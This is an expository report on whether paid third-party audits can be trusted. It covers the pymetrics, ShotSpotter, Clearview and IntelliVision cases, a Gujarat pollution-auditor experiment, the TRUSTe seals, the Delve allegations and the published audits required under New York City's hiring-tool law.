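The checks on live models turned out to matter most. Bommasani and colleagues later examined what happened to real applicants and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions. They estimate that pymetrics would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates if, in the affected positions, it had recommended every group at the same rate as the most successful group.

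This does not show that the Northeastern auditors made a mistake. They established that pymetrics properly ran its pre-release test on a panel of past players. They warned that they could not confirm that the panel resembled future applicants, and noted that the company's later checks, which were outside the audit's scope, were meant to deal with this. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it conducts "frequent checks" once a model is in use, because the mix of applicants can greatly affect the results. The 2026 figures suggest that these checks missed many problems or did not lead to a correction. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's (2026) request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

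Pymetrics' public description of the audit was a little broader than the audit. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that, according to Frida Polli, then the chief executive, pymetrics hired the Northeastern team to audit its tests to ensure they had no disparate impact by race or gender. An audit of the company's procedure can make such an impact less likely, but can't ensure there is none.

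A later document, Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, exaggerates more. It tells readers that a yearly bias audit under New York City's law "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant." Such an audit can help an employer meet one requirement of the city's law. It does not show whether the tool complies with federal law or with the rules on disability, which the impact ratios for race and sex do not address.

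### ShotSpotter and Edgeworth Analytics

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that listens for gunfire. Software identifies likely gunshots, a human reviewer confirms or dismisses each one, and the police receive alerts for those confirmed, ideally within 60 seconds. The company that runs it, since renamed SoundThinking, said that in 2019 and 2020 the system had "a 97% accuracy rate for real-time detections across all customers" (ShotSpotter, 2021). It also claimed a false positive rate of 0.5%, meaning that the system rarely reported gunfire when there was none.

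In July 2021, the consulting firm Edgeworth Analytics announced an audit, commissioned by ShotSpotter, "confirming" the 97% figure. The audit mainly examined whether the company's data and calculations supported its claim. According to Edgeworth Analytics (2022), ShotSpotter arrives at its figures by taking reports of possible errors from clients, deciding for itself which were errors, and keeping a list of those it accepts. A later edition, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022*, gives the rate as 97.69%.

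This method is weak because it counts an error only if someone notices and reports it. Suppose ShotSpotter sends 1,000 alerts in each of two cities, and officers in each find evidence of a shooting at 130 of them and nothing at the other 870. In the first city, 865 of the 870 were real gunshots that left no trace, and five were fireworks. In the second, 600 were real gunshots and 270 were fireworks or backfiring cars, but officers could prove this for only five. Both police departments report five errors, so the reported false positive rate is 0.5% in both cities, while the true rate is 0.5% in the first and 27% in the second.

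An auditor can check the company's list carefully and still be unable to tell these cities apart. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* defends the accuracy figures as based on feedback from a broad range of customers. That breadth helps if a few police departments are careless about reporting errors, but not if officers everywhere arrive at an empty street and can't tell what made the noise.

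*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company largely skipped the validation tests and error analysis that forensic methods are supposed to undergo. SoundThinking disputes this. Its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), addressed to a group that campaigns against the technology, rejects the charges that the company never published validation results and that Edgeworth's audit is unreliable. An auditor could get much better evidence by firing guns and setting off fireworks at recorded times and places across a city, without telling the reviewers, and counting the mistakes.

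Investigators who started from police records instead of the company's list got very different figures. A 2021 study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, found that 89% of alerts in Chicago led police to no gun-related crime, according to a summary from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026). New York City's elected financial watchdog reported in *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) that alerts identified confirmed shootings only 13% of the time. In the best month his office examined, the figure was 20%, according to Smart Cities Dive.

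The share of alerts that were right could be almost anywhere between 13% and 97%. Some unconfirmed alerts must have been real, because people who fire a gun often leave before the police come, and officers can miss a bullet casing in the dark. Edgeworth was therefore justified in objecting that a missing police report doesn't prove a false alarm. But the company's accuracy figure assumes that an alert was right if no one complained about it, and the lack of a complaint doesn't prove that.

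In New York, the performance targets that the police set for ShotSpotter also did not account for the many unconfirmed alerts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that ShotSpotter had met those targets. The Comptroller therefore recommended new accuracy standards that would take account of unconfirmed alerts. The police department neither agreed nor disagreed with this recommendation, and rejected a separate one not to renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation.

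SoundThinking (2024) replied that the comptroller's audit "measures the wrong thing". It thinks the system should be judged on whether it tells police about gunfire in real time, helps them respond quickly and saves lives. Those are reasonable tests of a police tool, and a system with many false alarms might still pass them. But Edgeworth's audit didn't apply them either, and the Ford School's summary cites research in Detroit that found no meaningful effect on police response times.

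### Clearview AI and IntelliVision

Clearview AI searches for a face among billions of photos that it has collected from the internet, and sells the service mainly to police. In 2019 it promoted a report by a three-member panel that rated the system 100% accurate for every racial group. The panel, made up of a retired judge, a computer scientist and a writer on urban policy, had submitted official portraits of 834 members of Congress and the Texas and California legislatures, and Clearview had found the right person every time.

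Clearview's promotional material said that the panel had followed the method of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. In 2018 the ACLU had used Amazon's face recognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members. The ACLU objected that the panel's test was nothing like its own, because the panel's test did not show what happens when police search for someone who isn't in the database.

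The objection is strong. Politicians are among the most photographed people on the internet, so nearly every search had a correct match in the database. Suppose police search for 1,000 people, 300 of whom are not in the database, and the software offers a wrong match for 10% of those 300. It would cast suspicion on 30 innocent people but could still score 100% on the panel's test. An official portrait is also much easier to match than a blurred image from a shop's security camera.

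The sample was also too small to support such a precise claim. By the rule of thumb for trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or one in 280, after 834 successes. For a racial group with 60 legislators in the sample, it could be as high as 5%, so the panel could not have shown that accuracy was the same for everyone.

Clearview later got better evidence by submitting its algorithm to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face recognition software on its own collections of images. In 2021 the algorithm ranked among the most accurate. A company can therefore be right about its product even when the test it cites doesn't show it. But NIST tested the algorithm on NIST's images, so the results are weak evidence of how often a police search of Clearview's own database leads to the wrong person.

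NIST's tests contradicted the advertising of IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software for uses such as home security. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, accused the company of claiming without enough evidence that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. According to the Commission, IntelliVision's algorithms were not among the 100 best in NIST's tests, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The Commission also said the company had advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them.

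IntelliVision settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court weighed the evidence. The settlement became final in January 2025 and bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the case but did not accept the argument that software is biased simply because its error rates differ between groups, since "bias" has several meanings. Still, IntelliVision had not told customers which meaning it intended, so he thought it needed evidence for every reasonable one. By that standard, a company that advertises an audited tool as "fair" would need much more evidence than an impact ratio above 0.80, though it could avoid the problem by advertising the ratio instead.

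### How a narrow finding becomes a broad claim

Companies often change auditors' findings in the same few ways when announcing them. Any one change may look like ordinary simplification, but companies often make several at once.

A company may claim a broader property than the one the auditor examined. pymetrics presents compliance with the four-fifths rule as an absence of bias, and ShotSpotter presents the share of alerts that no client successfully disputed as "accuracy". This is harder to notice when the broad word is also a technical term, because specialists and customers understand it differently. A company with several audits can also cite one in place of another. In 2019, for example, New York University's Policing Project assessed ShotSpotter's privacy risks at the company's request and found them relatively limited, but that finding has no bearing on whether the system can distinguish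 a gunshot from a firework.

A company's claim may also cover a broader **population** than the audit tested. Legislators with official portraits stand in for everyone the police might search for, and early-career candidates stand in for all job applicants. Auditors contribute to this when they choose a convenient group, but a company knows more about who its users are. For example, pymetrics knew which jobs its clients were filling, while its auditors had only summary data.

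Changes of **version** are harder for outsiders to see, because a company may sell many variants under one name. ORCAA left out HireVue's custom assessments, and Wilson and colleagues made no claim about models that pymetrics had adapted for particular clients. Both audits therefore gave the least coverage to customers with the most unusual requirements, who perhaps needed an audit most. A company could solve this by telling each customer whether the audit covered the version they are buying.

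When a company reports an old finding in the present tense, readers can't tell what period the audit covered. The Northeastern auditors said their findings applied only to the summer of 2020. ShotSpotter, to its credit, gave the years covered when it cited its 97% accuracy figure in 2021, and it later paid Edgeworth to examine more recent data. Repeating an audit keeps the figure current but also repeats any flaw in the method.

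Finally, companies often **don't mention faults**. HireVue's press release left out all four of ORCAA's concerns, although ORCAA had said they were not "looming risks" and had praised the company for seeking an audit at all. HireVue could have published them with little harm to itself. Its next announcement of this kind, three months later, was headed "Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of Hirevue assessments". By contrast, the pymetrics paper disclosed that no software control stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model, so customers who read it know to ask about that gap.

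## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the company be believed?

A company can quote its auditor faithfully and still mislead the public if the auditor was too lenient. Most auditors have a reason to be lenient, because the company they examine decides whether to hire them again. Whether they act on it depends largely on how likely they are to get caught and what they would lose if they were. The best evidence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. Auditors hired by factories reported many readings as within the legal limit when they were over it, and the same audit firms were much more honest when the factories neither chose nor paid them.

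### What the client controls

Larkfield has some control over every stage of its audit. It can ask three firms how they would test the tool and hire the one with the easiest test. It can leave age and disability out of the contract. An auditor who wants another month to look for the missing race records has to persuade Larkfield to pay for it. If the contract lets Larkfield decide what to publish, nobody outside will see a bad report. Larkfield also decides at the end of the year whether to renew the auditor's contract.

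Being chosen and paid by the company can affect even an honest auditor's result. The auditor has to decide, for example, whether 6,000 missing race records are a minor gap or a reason to withhold an opinion. An auditor who settles every doubtful point in the client's favour may sincerely believe each decision was fair.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this from other industries. Car owners were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their car, and stations that could sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories, auditors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before.

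### What might keep a hired auditor honest

An auditor also has something to lose by being lenient. Suppose future work for Larkfield is worth $400,000 in profit, and a failing verdict would raise the chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points. Failing the tool honestly would then cost the auditor $200,000 on average. If an undeserved pass were discovered, the auditor would lose $4 million in other business, damages and fines. Honesty is therefore the better financial choice only if the chance of discovery is above 5%. For hiring software that chance may well be lower, since rejected applicants rarely learn why a tool turned them down.

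Reputation is the most natural safeguard, but some clients will pay for an auditor known to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a famous name to protect when it audited the energy company Enron. It also earned large audit and consulting fees from Enron, and many people think its fear of losing them contributed to Enron overstating its profits by $1.5 billion.

Legal liability works only if someone who relied on the audit can sue. According to Edelman, TRUSTe, the seller of website privacy seals, ruled out such suits with terms that forbade visitors to rely on its certifications. He adds that attempts to hold rating agencies and financial auditors liable for their mistakes have had mixed results.

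A professional body can discipline auditors even if nobody sues. After Enron, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues cite research suggesting that its inspections improved audits by driving weaker firms out of the market. An accountant who signs a false SOC 2 report can face professional discipline, but no comparable body oversees everyone who offers an algorithm audit.

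Accreditation, in which an outside body approves auditors, is common where the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and every such scheme in the survey by Raji and colleagues had it. It can have real force. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, may withdraw accreditation from an auditor who certified a food supplier later linked to a disease outbreak. But entry requirements alone may do little. Several studies found that stricter or looser licensing rules made no meaningful difference to the quality of accountants.

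### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test a different audit arrangement. Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires and pays an audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the regulator.

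The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

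The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
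- Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. The hired auditors had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the re-checks found 59% over it. The hired auditors also put 73% of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the re-checks found only 19%. An invented reading in that range makes a factory appear legal without making it look suspiciously clean.

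The next table covers all the pollutants, with approximate figures calculated from the published estimates.

| | Auditor hired by the factory | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the re-check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Both columns come from the same season, so the comparison is between two groups of factories, not two years.

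The improvement came from the same audit firms reporting more honestly. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. A given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones. Some false reporting continued. Assigned auditors put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

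About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping their readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

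The dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, while the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator's penalties made an honest report a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

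Because the researchers introduced the rules as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Assigned auditors did report noticeably higher pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The package cost about $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits, by an estimate the researchers call tentative. They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if factory auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

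### What could work for algorithms

A public body could assign auditors to hiring tools in much the same way and pay them from a levy on vendors. Re-checks might be easier than in Gujarat, where a factory's emissions could change within ten days, because a vendor can keep an exact copy of the audited version and its test data for another auditor to repeat the test.

Even occasional re-checks are a threat to an auditor who falsifies results. If each audit has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them re-checked.

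An accurate audit would be harder to define for algorithms than for pollution in Gujarat, where each pollutant had a legal limit and a standard way to measure it. Two honest auditors of a hiring tool may group applicants differently or choose different cut-off scores and reach opposite verdicts, so a bonus for agreeing with the re-check could penalize reasonable judgment. The bonus would work best for narrow tasks, such as calculating an impact ratio from a fixed set of records. The rules would also have to set the audit's scope, because a vendor that can't choose its auditor could still keep the auditor away from the tool's weak points.

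AI systems can also take much longer to understand than a textile plant, which an auditor can inspect in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn about a client, though this also gives auditor and client more time to become friendly.

The most serious difference is that factories had to take part. A factory that filed no audit risked closure, yet about 30% filed none in a given year. A software vendor with no such duty could turn down an auditor it didn't choose. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, whereas most published algorithm audits go to buyers, who may not read them closely.

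### The websites that wanted a seal

When companies choose whether to be certified, the certifier's standards also affect who applies. A trust seal that is easy to get may appeal most to companies that would struggle to win trust without it. This would be adverse selection, which occurs when one side of a deal knows more than the other and the terms attract the worst candidates. For example, health insurance sold at a single price appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

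Edelman's study of TRUSTe tests whether trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have its seal, since only then should the seal raise a visitor's trust. It found the seal on 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) and 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites (0.38%), so untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it.

SiteAdvisor produced the safety ratings with automated tests. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Sites that offer downloads or ask for email addresses have more ways to fail such tests and might also be more likely to buy a seal, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only those sites. TRUSTe's members still did worse.

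The membership also seems to have deteriorated over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman had no safety ratings from the earlier years, so he judged past members by their later behaviour and would have missed any change in a site's behaviour. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% in his main comparison, which included only popular sites.

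TRUSTe rarely punished its members. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The results are limited because the main comparison relies on only 50 untrustworthy members. TRUSTe's rules also did not restrict how many emails a site sent or what software it offered, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Visitors probably didn't know this, and Edelman argues that they took the seal as a general sign of good business practice.

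The record of a rival seal, BBBOnLine, suggests that payment by the certified company is not the whole problem. BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year, similar to TRUSTe's fees, but examined applicants more thoroughly. Three of its 287 members in the data, or about 1%, were untrustworthy, although the numbers are too small to show that its members were more trustworthy than sites without a seal. But the more careful programme stayed small, issuing only 631 certificates. It had a backlog of applications and later closed to new applicants.

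In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 to carry out the yearly re-checks it advertised. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. The case supports Edelman's view that the company's checks were weak, but it mostly concerns a later period than his data and did not test whether certified sites were less safe than others.

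### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict of interest, because the company that issues a bond often pays for the rating and can choose between agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake.

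Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, credit rating agencies had to charge issuers upfront. An issuer that has already paid can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the rating, but it can still take its next bond to another agency.

### The Delve affair

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports and other assessments. Software like Delve's organises the evidence that a client protects its data properly, and an independent accounting firm is then supposed to test that evidence and reach its own conclusion. In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of Delve's clients, writing as Deepdelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the independent review was a sham.

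According to Deepdelver, Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and audit firms signed them without real checks. The post alleges that Delve produced identical reports for all its clients and supplied made-up evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also says that more than 99% of clients in the previous six months went through just two audit firms.

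As evidence, Deepdelver's post links to copies of clients' confidential audit reports and of the online spreadsheet that had exposed them to anyone who opened it. Deepdelver also compared experiences with employees of other clients and described using Delve's software. Before Deepdelver's company had done any work, the software offered it a public page listing the company's security measures, including data recovery exercises that never took place. When the company worried that it would not pass, Delve reportedly replied that it had never failed an audit.

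The price was also suspicious, if Deepdelver reports it correctly. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then cut the price to $6,000 and added certification to a security standard and a 200-hour test by specialists trying to break in. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the specialists, they would have earned only $30 an hour. The audits in Gujarat were similarly suspicious because they cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

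This section relies mainly on Delve's accuser, Deepdelver, for its account of the company's denial. Deepdelver writes that Delve "flat-out denied everything" when clients asked about the leak, and that it blamed jealous competitors. Ben Sherry, a reporter for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Delve did not respond to a request for comment.

Some of the allegations would be easier for an outsider to check than others. Similar wording in the reports would prove little, since SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard text and companies using the same software may have similar controls. Identical test results, or the same mistake repeated in reports on different companies, would be much harder to explain innocently, but even that evidence would not show what each auditor knew when signing.

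Deepdelver also admits that the author's company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The admission is embarrassing enough to be believable, and it shows why such a scheme could last. The client wanted a quick report, the seller wanted a sale, and the people who would rely on the report had no part in the deal.

The evidence for how companies responded is stronger than the evidence for the alleged fraud. Sherry reported that technology firms were distancing themselves from Delve. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve by 9 April 2026, but still describes the fraud as an accusation. Companies may make such business decisions to protect their own reputations, so these decisions don't prove that any audit report was false.

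### Auditors the company did not choose

Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be little better than a self-audit if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and has few obligations after the audit. They want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditors, or a central fund to pay them. They also want to make it easier for journalists, academics and campaigners to investigate systems uninvited.

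One argument for uninvited auditors is that they ask questions that companies would not think of or would prefer to avoid. A company that sells software to the police naturally listens to them, but people in the neighbourhoods they patrol may have different concerns. Even an independent public agency can miss an important question. NIST had tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after outside researchers published *Gender Shades*, a study of how accurately commercial software classified the gender of people with lighter and darker skin. NIST then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

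Uninvited auditors can also return after a company says it has fixed a problem. Raji and colleagues credit repeated outside audits with revealing that Facebook's job and housing adverts still discriminated against minority users after the company had said they would not.

The main argument for hired auditors is that they can see more than outsiders. The Northeastern team could not have run its tests on pymetrics' code and training data without the company's help. Outsiders may face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying how it delivers adverts, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

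Raji and colleagues agree that poor access is the greatest weakness of AI auditing, but they don't think a company has to choose its auditor to grant access. Every audit system they surveyed in other industries gave auditors some access to confidential information. NIST, for example, can test face recognition software while the companies keep the details of their models secret. An invitation doesn't guarantee good access either. Social scientists who worked with Facebook's cooperation received data that was late, incomplete and not clearly explained.

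| | Hired by the company | Uninvited | Assigned by a public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | Usually the company and auditor together | The auditor | The public body or the law |
| Likely access | Potentially deep, if the company agrees | Public product and whatever data the auditor can collect | As much as the rules require |
| Who can hold back a bad result | Often the company | The auditor, though legal threats may delay it | Depends on the rules |
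| Main risk | Leniency to keep the client | Misreading a system seen only from outside | Too little time or expertise |

Uninvited auditors have their own interests. Journalists need a story, academics need a new result and campaigners need support for their cause, so an investigation that finds nothing wrong may never be published. A company that publishes only good audits creates the opposite bias. A buyer may therefore find a favourable report on a vendor's website and a damning study of the same tool in a newspaper, and both may be accurate.

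## What happened where the law required audits to be published?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it made employers publish the results. The law brought to light some unfavourable figures that companies would probably have kept to themselves. But most employers published nothing, and outsiders could rarely tell which were breaking the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, makes it harder for companies to avoid publishing.

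### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to choose among job applicants or employees seeking promotion. They may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The duty falls on the employer, although most employers rent their software. If the hospital that bought Larkfield's tool were in New York City, the hospital would need the audit, not Larkfield.

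The audit compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that only scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate the impact ratios. The median is easy to apply, but few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants, and the ratio can be quite different at another cut-off.

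The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or in the outcome, though the employer may pay the fee. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide much else, including how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may exclude certain periods, as long as the summary discloses this.

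The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, or test whether high scorers turn out to be good employees.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

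Suppose two hospitals use the same Larkfield score to shortlist nurses. One gives the score a weight of 40%, and experience and references 30% each. The other gives experience 40%, and the score and references 30% each. Only the first hospital needs an audit, even if the score determines the outcome for just as many applicants at the second. Applicants can't see the weights, and an employer that wants to avoid the law can adjust them.

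In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) measured how many employers published audits or notices. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for them as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
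| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so 5% is probably too high for employers of this kind.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without an audit on its website might use no automated tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might also be waiting for an auditor, be hiding a bad result, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has done anything wrong, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those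 said the law did not apply to them.

Under New York's law, every employer that published no audit could offer an innocent explanation, which may well be true. A duty to publish should instead make silence look even worse than it does when disclosure is voluntary, where, in theory, buyers can already assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

The published documents were also hard to find and use. Some employers put them in their website's footer, while others put them in FAQs or long lists of legal notices. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

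The law changed what some employers do. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. It's unclear whether this helps applicants, because the recruiters who replace the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires an audit of them.

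### Why an employer might pay for an audit and hide it

An employer with a bad audit result may be safer withholding it, even though that breaks the law. A published low ratio can be used against the employer in court, while fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert.

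Wright and colleagues argue that a federal or private case could cost an employer much more than the city's fines, but the federal case they cite is not a good example. It concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, and the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled it for $365,000, less than the city's maximum fine for a year. But employers presumably weigh the fines they are likely to pay, not the maximum, and the city has rarely acted against anyone.

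There is some evidence that employers hid bad results. Without duplicates, the 18 reports came to 13, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.80 but took it down before the students began their search. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool.

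The auditors' accounts are the best evidence here because auditors see results that the public doesn't. But these accounts are impressions from interviews, and nobody has counted the missing audits.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had published an audit.

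In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were that low, because a single report contains many ratios. The 13 earlier reports averaged about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, about half of such reports would contain at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50). Ratios from the same tool aren't really independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

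All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The law had some effect, because voluntary announcements rarely include such figures. A buyer or a civil rights lawyer who finds one of these audits can see which groups the tool selected less often.

The audits were much less successful at presenting information in a consistent form:

| Problem | Share of audits |
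|---|---|
| Researchers couldn't find when the employer first used the tool, which the rules require it to disclose | 86% |
| The tool had assessed applicants whose race or sex was unknown | 83% |
| Researchers couldn't identify the job | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio was above 1 | 54% |

An impact ratio should never be above 1, because the rules tell auditors to divide by the highest rate of any group. Auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing that rate. The rules let them leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and some apparently compared every group with the highest rate among the remaining groups. Because of this exception, the audits also often give no ratio for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

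Missing data on race or sex can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.80, and another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If those 500 were all women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 400/1,500, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If it selected them all, women's rate would be 60%, higher than the men's 50%.

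Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. These results show that many ratios above 0.80 are less certain than they look. Neither figure estimates how many tools are biased, since both allow for very unfavourable outcomes among the unknown applicants.

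Auditors may use test data if an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful calculation, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. With a large enough sample, random scores give every group about the same rate, so this kind of audit would give almost any tool a good ratio.

Real data could be uninformative too, because the rules let employers pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include some of the same results for HireVue's software. Someone applying to JetBlue may therefore learn almost nothing about how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

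Readers also cannot easily track a tool over time. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Several employers or auditors posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier figures. The city does not keep a public collection of the reports.

### Harver's 2025 audit

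Harver, which now owns pymetrics, combined its own plain-language summary and the audit summary and opinion of its auditor, BABL AI, in one document. This is unusually useful because readers can compare the auditor's conclusions with the company's interpretation of them.

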